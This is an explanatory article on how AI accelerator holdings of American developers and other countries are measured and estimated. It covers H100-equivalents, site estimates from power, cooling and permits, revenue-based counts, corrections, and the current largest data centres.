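# How many AI accelerators American developers have, and how the totals compare with China and other countries

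## What does an accelerator count measure?

An AI accelerator is a computer chip that does a huge number of multiplications and additions in parallel, the operations that make up almost all of a neural network's computation. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips that drew images for video games. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend are also accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, the H100, cost about $34,000 at release, and one accelerator at full load draws roughly as much electricity as a microwave oven. Epoch AI is a research organisation that publishes estimates of how many of these chips exist and who has them.

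The most capable American models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These companies use hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022. The number of accelerators has become a common measure of what a company or country can do in AI, but "100,000 GPUs" can describe very different amounts of computing, partly because some chips are many times faster than others, and partly because people mean different things when they say a company has them.

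### Why one model needs many chips

Training produces a model by using chips to process vast amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Developers also use a good deal of computing for experiments that never become products.

Both kinds of work are too large for a single chip. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 about 1,600 years. A hundred thousand H100s would take about six days, though in practice no chip sustains its top speed. Memory is also a limit. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so just storing one copy takes thirteen chips.

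Training and inference put different demands on the connections between chips. In training, the chips keep exchanging results, so slow links slow the whole run. Inference requests from different users are largely independent, so a company can spread them over many separate groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model.

### Five meanings of "a company's GPUs"

A cluster is a set of accelerators on a network fast enough for them to work on one job. Where a cluster ends is not always clear. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes "pods" of up to 9,216 TPUs, in which each chip exchanges data with its neighbours at up to 1,200 gigabytes a second. Traffic beyond the pod travels over the ordinary data-centre network, at 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second per chip.

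A site is one data-centre campus, which may hold several clusters or a single large one. A fleet is all the accelerators a company has across its sites, which can mean those it owns or those it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts those chips under the cloud companies, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts them under the developers. Neither list is wrong, but adding a figure from one to a figure from the other can count some chips twice. In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. An owners' list counts those chips under SpaceXAI, and a users' list counts them under Anthropic.

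The gap matters most for Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total and three times what OpenAI was using. But Google rents much of this to outside customers and uses another part for search, advertising and recommendations. Epoch AI guesses that slightly under half went to Google DeepMind, and is not sure that DeepMind had more computing power than OpenAI.

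A count of the accelerators a developer uses also depends on how it treats those that cloud companies use to serve the developer's models to their own customers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its customers on its own machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) leaves that capacity out of OpenAI's total, though it may be as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. The same estimates include the equivalent capacity for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays its cloud partners for it.

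Finally, an accelerator count can be for a country. The number of chips that belong to Chinese companies is different from the number in China, because Chinese companies can rent machines in other countries and American cloud companies build data centres abroad.

### Ordered, sold, delivered, operating

Developers can order computing capacity years before it is available. In April 2026 Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of additional capacity, which the two companies will bring online over a number of years. Announcements of new sites likewise emphasize the finished size, although the buildings open in stages, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes that companies do not always give the dates of the intermediate stages. Chips bound for China also need an American export licence, and even licensed chips may never ship.

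A sale is more definite, but a chip that has been sold may not be running yet. Nvidia records revenue when it hands hardware to its immediate customer, which is often a firm that assembles servers. The servers must then be delivered to a data centre, installed and connected. CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said weeks. Sales are growing so fast that these delays leave a large number of sold chips not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this error is probably small for now because most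 of the chips are fairly new.

The same uncertainty appears at single sites. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to have a million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. They cited a claim by Amazon but could not confirm that all of the chips were operating. Epoch AI's later documentation gives a figure of about 700,000 deployed there at the end of 2025. Chips that Amazon had bought but not yet switched on may account for some of the difference.

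### The H100-equivalent

To add up chips of different speeds, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e:

**H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit speed of the chip, in TFLOP/s ÷ 1,979)**

A TFLOP/s is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, and 1,979 is the figure for the H100. The total for a mixed fleet is the sum of the products for each type of chip. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. Chips process less precise numbers faster, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because it believes the major developers now use it widely in both training and inference. The choice makes little difference when comparing most pairs of chips, because lower precision speeds them up in the same proportion.

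"Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication. Manufacturers often advertise a higher "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches only when it can skip numbers that are zero. *Trainium2 Architecture*, a document from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists 1,299 TFLOP/s dense and 2,563 sparse. Mistakenly dividing the sparse speed by the H100's dense speed would rate a Trainium2 at 1.3 H100s instead of the correct 0.66.

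In the table below, the speeds of most Nvidia and AMD chips come from *Chip Specifications*, which the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis compiles for its benchmarks. The figure for Amazon's newest chip comes from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). Nvidia designed the H20, a slowed-down relative of the H100, to fit under American export limits, according to the think tank IFP. Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 TFLOP/s. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no published 8-bit speed, so You et al. assume it is about twice the chip's 16-bit speed.

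| Chip | Designer | Peak dense 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | H100e per chip | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1,979 | 1.00 | SemiAnalysis |
| H200 | Nvidia | 1,979 | 1.00 | SemiAnalysis |
| H20 | Nvidia | 296 | 0.15 | Nvidia |
| B200 | Nvidia | 4,500 | 2.27 | SemiAnalysis |
| GB200, GB300 | Nvidia | 5,000 | 2.53 | SemiAnalysis |
| TPU7x (TPUv7) | Google | 4,614 | 2.33 | Google Cloud |
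| Trainium2 | Amazon | 1,299 | 0.66 | AWS |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | 2,520 | 1.27 | AWS |
| MI325X | AMD | 2,615 | 1.32 | SemiAnalysis |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 1,500–1,600 (assumed) | 0.76–0.81 | You and colleagues |

The fastest chip here has about 17 times the computing power of the slowest, so a site with more chips can have less total computing power. The 700,000 Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle come to 700,000 × 0.66, or about 460,000 H100e. A fleet of 200,000 GB200s would come to 200,000 × 2.53, or about 505,000 H100e, with less than a third as many chips.

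Raw counts can also understate growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to two million H100e. Computing power grew more than the chip count because the mix had shifted towards faster models.

### What the unit leaves out

The formula includes only one property of a chip, its peak arithmetic speed on paper. It does not include memory, which often limits inference. To generate each piece of text, a chip must read the model's weights from memory, and if this is slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Training is less affected because the chips process data in large batches and reuse each weight many times after reading it. Epoch AI therefore considers the conversion most accurate for training.

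The H200 is the clearest case of a chip that is better at inference than its rating implies. Its factor is 1.0, the same as the H100's, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it 43% faster. This is relevant to China because the H200 is the chip that the United States has allowed approved Chinese buyers to purchase since December 2025.

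Memory also complicates the example from Indiana. A Trainium2 reads 2.9 terabytes a second from memory and a GB200 reads 8, so the 700,000 Trainium2 chips together have about 27% more memory bandwidth than the 200,000 GB200s. They also have nearly twice as much memory. The Trainium2 fleet might therefore be more useful for some inference work, even though it is 9% smaller in H100e.

Links between chips, by contrast, can raise the value of a GB200 relative to an H100. H100s sit in servers of eight, where each chip can send data to the others at 450 gigabytes a second, but to chips in other servers at only 50. GB200s sit in racks of 72, where any chip can send data to any other at 900 gigabytes a second. A large model that must be split across several H100 servers may fit inside one GB200 rack, and in that case a GB200 can be worth well over 2.5 H100s.

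Nvidia's recent chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are accurate enough for some inference. The H100 has no 4-bit mode. At 4 bits, the GB300 reaches 15,000 TFLOP/s and the GB200 reaches 10,000, yet both count as 2.53 H100e. Jason Li of Epoch AI built an alternative index for inference that includes memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Totals in H100e therefore seem to understate how quickly inference capacity has been growing.

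Software affects how much of a chip's rated speed a user gets. No accelerator has deeper software support than the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, and engineers have had years to tune programs for it. The same program will tend to reach a smaller share of peak speed on a chip with less mature software, so the H100e figure will overstate how that chip compares with an H100. Epoch AI adds that model design and network layout can also make actual performance differ substantially from the specification.

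Accelerators of different makes also differ in memory and software, so a 10% gap between two such fleets is no evidence of which can do more. A several-fold gap in H100e is much harder to explain by those differences, at least for training.

### IT power

Companies often disclose electrical power instead of chip counts, so analysts estimate the number of chips from the power. They need to know the IT power, which is the most power that the computing equipment can draw, including the accelerators, the rest of the servers and the network. A building's total power is typically about 1.3 times the IT power because it also covers cooling and other loads.

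An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip. Networking and other equipment raise that to about 1,450 watts of IT power, and the building's overhead raises it to nearly 1,900. The same figure in megawatts can therefore mean quite different numbers of chips, depending on which of these loads the company counted. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI interprets this as IT power, which gives about 1.7 million H100e. If OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings, the estimate would drop to just over one million.

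The amount of computing a megawatt can power also varies by chip. Epoch AI's documentation lists about 870 watts of IT power for a Trainium2 and about 2,090 for a GB200. The 700,000 Trainium2 chips in the example would need about 610 megawatts. The 200,000 GB200s would need about 420, and their combined arithmetic speed is slightly higher.

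## Where do the figures come from, and how can they be checked?

No public register records how many accelerators a company has, so Epoch AI and commercial research firms such as SemiAnalysis estimate the totals from satellite and aerial images and from what companies, suppliers and local authorities publish. For some estimates, researchers work out how many chips a data center could power. For others, they use a chip maker's revenue to work out how many chips it sold, and to whom.

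### What companies disclose

Developers seldom publish chip counts, and those they publish can be ambiguous. A GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs, but people in the industry usually mean a single GPU when they count GB200s. xAI planned 550,000 GB200s and GB300s for Colossus 2, its second Memphis site. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware took this to mean more than a million GPUs (*Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI GPUs*), but six months later it described the plan as 550,000 accelerators.

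Securities filings are more reliable, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, filed a prospectus (an S-1) in May 2026 before listing its shares. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the prospectus lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with about 210 megawatts of "compute power", a term it does not define. GB200 servers draw about 1,833 watts per GPU, or 202 megawatts for 110,000 GPUs, so Epoch AI takes the figure to cover only the servers, not the rest of the IT equipment.

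Suppliers' orders can also provide evidence. xAI rents gas turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a publicly traded company. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reported that xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's 1,700-megawatt order book, or about 1,140 megawatts. This suggests how much power xAI planned to have, but not how many chips it had installed.

Another way to estimate OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals is to divide their yearly rate of cloud spending by the cost of renting one H100e for a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its estimates of developers' computing puts Anthropic's spending at the end of 2024 at a rate of $3.58 billion a year, and the rental price at $1.95 an hour, or about $17,000 for the 8,760 hours in a year. At that price, Anthropic could have rented about 209,000 H100e. Both inputs are uncertain, because the press reported spending for whole years, during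 which the fleet was growing fast, and contract prices are private.

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power it has, so estimates of its computing capacity based on spending can be compared with estimates based on power. For the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100e and the power method gives 1.74 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

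Anthropic has published no such power figure. The main source for the end of 2025 is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI may have been biased because it competes with Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much on cloud computing that year as OpenAI, a much lower share than the memo gives for capacity. Both shares could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI uses the memo but gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

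### From a building to a chip count

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they have rows of cooling units and backup generators outside, and a substation nearby. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free satellite images, at about ten metres per pixel, can show land clearing and new roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at about 30 centimetres per pixel.

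The cooling equipment matters because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres describes a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. The calculation is then:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

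The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

Few sites allow such a direct check. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using those same estimates, so the model may be less accurate at a new site. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the model's figure. Overall, Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

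Permits provide a second estimate of power. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which shows how many generators the owner plans and how large they are. Operators often install enough backup for the whole site at full load, but many of the largest AI sites now have less. What a company is allowed to build can also differ from what it has built. In May 2026 Cleanview, which tracks power projects, listed about 400 megawatts of xAI turbines that had permits but were not yet installed. At Colossus 1, according to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but an aerial survey in the spring of 2025 found 35.

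Once analysts have an estimate of power, they can work out the number of chips:

**Number of chips = IT power ÷ IT watts per installed chip**

Analysts then convert that number to H100e. Both steps depend on which chip the site contains, which they usually do not know. Epoch AI generally assumes that a site contains whatever its owner was buying about three months before it opened. A wrong guess can change the estimate substantially, because 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 121,000 H100e.

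Researchers disagree about how much satellite images can contribute. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellites are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their electricity use are hard to determine from an image. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellite images cannot show the chips but considers them useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. For example, Khazna, a builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been only nearing completion in August.

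Epoch AI sometimes adds thermal images and video from drones, which help to show whether a site is running. Even if a site's electricity use were measured directly, dividing the average draw by the watts per chip would give too few chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres' average draw is typically only 60–80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

### A worked example: New Carlisle

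The cooling model does not work at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, because the campus, like many Amazon data centres, cools its equipment directly with air and has no external cooling units to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead combines a permit for the backup generators with satellite images of each building's progress. The estimates come to about 57 megawatts of IT power per building.

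Epoch AI counted eleven buildings as operational on 23 December 2025. Seven had been running since June. The other four had had complete roofs for more than seven months, and their generators looked finished. Eleven buildings come to 626 megawatts, so:

626 million watts ÷ 871 watts per chip ≈ 719,000 Trainium2 chips

719,000 × 0.656 ≈ 470,000 H100e

Epoch AI used this same calculation to get its figure of about 700,000 chips, so the match is not independent confirmation. The best independent evidence is a statement by the chief executive of AWS in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. According to Epoch AI, seven buildings were operating there at that point, with 398 megawatts of power. At 871 watts per chip, that is enough for 457,000 chips, 9% fewer than the AWS figure.

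Amazon has not published the power of its Trainium2 servers, so the estimate of 871 watts per chip may be too high. If 500,000 chips were sharing 398 megawatts, each used 796 watts, and the eleven buildings in December could have held 786,000 chips. But the 500,000 may not all have been in Indiana. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* described nearly 500,000 chips spread across data centres in the United States. Those chips belong to Project Rainier, Amazon's system for Anthropic. Semafor's *AWS' massive multi-state AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* reported that the project also has a location in Pennsylvania.

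If Epoch AI's general margin of 1.4 applies to the December estimate, the actual number could be from about 510,000 to a million chips. The lower end is close to what AWS reported in October, and the upper end is the million that You and colleagues had expected by January 2026.

### From a chip maker's revenue to its customers

The revenue method includes chips in data centers that nobody has found. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, report their revenue every quarter. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides the reported revenue among the different chips, then divides each chip's share by its average price to get the number sold.

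The mix of chips is a major source of error. Suppose, using invented prices, that a company earns $10 billion from H100s at $25,000 each and a newer chip at $40,000 that is 2.5 times as fast. At the extremes, it sold either 400,000 H100s or 250,000 of the newer chip, equivalent to 625,000 H100e. Nvidia occasionally discloses total sales of its Hopper and Blackwell generations, which narrows the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components notes that unsold stock is harder to estimate, because Nvidia and AMD report it in dollars and analysts must work back from the cost of the parts.

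Epoch AI has no comparable revenue figures for Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend, so it uses Amazon's own disclosures for Trainium and other firms' estimates for Ascend. It is not clear whether these figures refer to chips sold or installed. Estimates of China's domestic chips are therefore less certain than those of Nvidia's sales.

Epoch AI next divides the chips among their owners. Its *FAQ* on chip owners lists the evidence as chip makers' disclosures, press reports and the part of analysts' research that is free to read. Epoch AI then runs the calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from a plausible range. The published estimate is the median of the results, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

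Two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which one has more chips, because part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold overall. An error in that figure would move every customer's total in the same direction.

To estimate how many of the chips sold are running, Epoch AI assumes that installation takes between 1.5 and 6 months. Of the about 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025, it estimates that about 3.4 million were in operation, with a 90% interval of 2.6 to 4.6 million. The delay varies. In early 2025, overheating racks held up many GB200 installations for months, even after the cloud companies had received the servers.

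An estimate based on buildings is a useful check on this result only if the two are independent. They are not independent for xAI, because Epoch AI bases its figure for the chips xAI owns on its own study of xAI's sites. Its figure for Amazon also draws partly on its study of Amazon's sites.

### Did xAI have 230,000 GPUs?

In July 2025 Elon Musk said that xAI was training its Grok models with 230,000 GPUs. These were 200,000 H100s and H200s, plus 30,000 GB200s, all at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Together they come to about 276,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that they needed about 340 megawatts of IT power.

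The local grid could not have supplied that much. In May, Memphis's electricity utility said it was providing 150 megawatts and expected to add another 150 in the autumn. xAI's gas turbines could have made up at least part of the difference. In images from September, the new substation looked finished but did not appear to be connected to the building. xAI had also removed some of its chillers while it installed larger cooling towers. Epoch AI therefore lowered its estimate of what was running to 209,000 H100e, and restored the full 276,000 from November. If that is right, about a quarter of the site's computing power was not running for part of the autumn, though xAI may well have had all the chips.

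In May 2026, Anthropic announced a deal to rent the site and gave its size as over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts. That roughly supports Musk's figure and suggests that the 30,000 GB200s were single GPUs, since counting two for each would have brought the total to 260,000. Anthropic had reason to know what it was paying for, but it may have repeated SpaceX's count.

The cooling equipment is not enough to determine the number of GPUs. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's power estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. If all of that power went to IT equipment, it could run between 135,000 and 340,000 GPUs with this mix of chips. Musk's claim of 230,000 is plausible, but no outsider has publicly reported counting the chips.

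Musk's claim about Colossus 2 was much less accurate. In January 2026 he announced that it was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's images showed about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power even in winter. Epoch AI estimates that the IT power was 239 megawatts at the time. Four months after the announcement, SpaceX's own prospectus gave about one gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined.

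### Mistakes and corrections

Outside estimates can also be badly wrong. The largest correction was to Epoch AI's estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which it had based partly on what it thought Amazon was installing for Project Rainier. In March 2026 Epoch AI switched to Amazon's own disclosures, and its estimate fell from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* for chip sales.

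Epoch AI first mistook the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which need a different formula.

An estimate of a site's computing power can be wrong even when the estimate of its electrical power is about right. In November 2026 Epoch AI revised its figures for Huawei's data centre in Wuhu, China. The estimate of electrical power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but the estimate of computing power fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI had assumed that the site held about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, but now estimates about 23,000, along with older and newer Huawei chips and about 84,000 of Nvidia's much slower H20s. Identifying the chips is a particular problem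 in China, where one site may hold several generations of domestic chips as well as imports.

Dates are another common source of error. Epoch AI had six separate estimates of the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and they agreed fairly well, at 139 to 190 megawatts including cooling. But it was wrong about how many buildings were running. In April 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied in a post that only 200 megawatts were operational. Epoch AI moved its date for 600 megawatts from 1 April to late May, as recorded in the *Changelog* for its data-centre database. Also in April, a person in the industry told Epoch AI that some of the buildings at Meta's Prometheus site were not for the AI chips it had assumed, so it cut the site's expected final size from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e.

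Estimates can also go out of date quickly. At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI doubled its figure for Abilene within five days, from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100e, partly to revise its earlier estimate and partly because another stage had opened. Two published figures for the same site may differ only because of their dates.

### How much of the world's computing has a known address?

Epoch AI's site database launched in November 2025, covering 13 American data centres with about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 86 sites and a share of 44%. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46% of the AI computing power in operation, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database recently listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

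The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales. The missing chips are also unlikely to be a random sample, because the database mostly covers large American sites that opened in 2024 or later. Many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing, and together they could hold a great deal of computing power. The database is therefore better for comparing the largest American sites than for estimating the total for a company or country. Chip sales are usually a better starting point for those totals.

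### What governments require

For a short time the United States planned to collect some of this information directly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to clusters in a single data centre with a network faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second. At 8-bit precision, that peak is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, or less than a fifth of Colossus 1's computing power.

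In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025. No general federal duty to report clusters appears to have replaced it. Even under the order, companies would have reported to the government, not the public.

The remaining rules don't require developers to report how many accelerators they have. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing used in training, and to notify the European Commission when a model passes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but this information covers only the training of a particular model. A separate EU energy rule requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their installed power and energy use, but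 not their accelerators. In the United States, the most useful compulsory disclosures are still local air permits and, for listed companies, securities filings, neither of which has to include a chip count.

No public system exists for auditing a fleet of accelerators on site. American officials can inspect exported chips through end-use checks, but these cover particular shipments and need the host country's cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists proposes satellite images as one of several ways to verify future international agreements on AI. An inspector would still have to go inside a data center to count the chips.

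Chips could also be used to verify their own location. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which returns a reply signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed location checks for US exports of advanced chips. By December 2025, Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers can choose to install. Such checks could reveal that an exported chip had been moved to another country. To audit all of an owner's chips, an inspector would also need a complete list of them, because a chip missing from the list would never receive a message.

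## How large are the biggest American data centres, and how fast are they growing?

The largest known AI data centre at the start of December 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that the site's accelerators add up to 1,475,000 H100e and can draw 1,246 megawatts of IT power. The next four sites are also American, and each has between 50% and 70% as much computing power. In September 2024, the largest known data centre had 100,000 H100e.

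### The record since 2024

The table below combines the list of record holders that Epoch AI published in June 2026 with its later corrections for individual sites.

| Date | Largest site | Chip owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
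| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 388,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

The dates are approximate, because Epoch AI often infers them from how finished a building looks. For a record holder, it expects the size to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and the date within three months, about 80% of the time. These estimates are too imprecise to show which data centre was the largest when two were close in size. The table therefore leaves out the single day in June 2026 when, by Epoch AI's dates, Fairwater Atlanta was the largest before Colossus 2 passed it.

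In the June list, Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, also set the record twice, with 490,000 H100e from late February and 760,000 from late May. Epoch AI has since lowered those figures, apparently because they included buildings that were standing but not yet running. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026), updated in October, puts the site at 419,000 H100e from January until the end of August.

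The best evidence for the correction is an infrared video that a drone took on 31 August. Meta houses many of its chips there in large weatherproof tents, and the video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents in a group of six. At the gas power plant next to them, turbines with about 139 of the plant's 200 megawatts of capacity were running. The share of tents in use, two-thirds, was therefore close to the 69% share of turbine capacity. With those four tents, the site came to 536,000 H100e, less than half of Colossus 2. If the new figures are right, Prometheus has never held the record.

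### The largest sites now

The next table shows the five largest sites by computing power, plus Fairwater Wisconsin, which is smaller today but may become the largest in 2028. The B200 and B300 are the GPUs inside Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 modules.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | GB200, GB300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
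| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | B200, B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | B300 | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | GB200 | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | B200 | 369 | 446,000 | 1,209 |

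Colossus 2 has the best-documented chip count, at least up to the summer. SpaceX's prospectus lists a first batch of about 110,000 GB200s, a second of 110,000 GB300s and a third of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Those 440,000 GPUs amount to 1,112,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks the third batch was running by mid-June, when the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generating capacity for about 900. The estimate has risen by another 363,000 H100e since early November, but this last quarter of the total is less certain because SpaceX's published counts do not cover it. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers.

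Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is the first site of Stargate, the programme to build data centres for OpenAI. It has eight 103-megawatt buildings, each with room for about 50,000 GB200s. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), the first was fully running in September 2025. A year later, Clay Magouyrk of Oracle told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight. Epoch AI has counted the last two since 1 November because Building 8 looked roughly the same in a satellite image from March as Building 3 had seven months before it opened. If those two are late, Abilene has 764,000 H100e and drops from second place to fifth.

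Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has 18 buildings in operation. The first 16 have 910 megawatts, enough for a little over a million Trainium2 chips at 871 watts per chip. The other two have more computing power per megawatt, about the same as Epoch AI uses for the Trainium3 chips it expects in later buildings, so it has probably assumed Trainium3 here too. Epoch AI counts these two as operating since October, but that date is also an estimate. It uses a rule of thumb that an Amazon building opens about five months after its roof is complete, and adds four months because the equipment around these two was unfinished.

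The current figure for Prometheus, 770,000 H100e, also depends on a date set in advance. It matches a stage that Epoch AI had scheduled for 30 November, when it expected two gas plants to be fully running. The site runs the length of a business park and includes conventional buildings and space that Meta rents from other companies, as well as the tents.

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites probably supply OpenAI with computing power for training. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) counts four buildings in Fayetteville, Georgia, which the developer QTS built for Microsoft. The second two opened in June 2026 and doubled the site's capacity. At the Wisconsin site, only one building is running so far.

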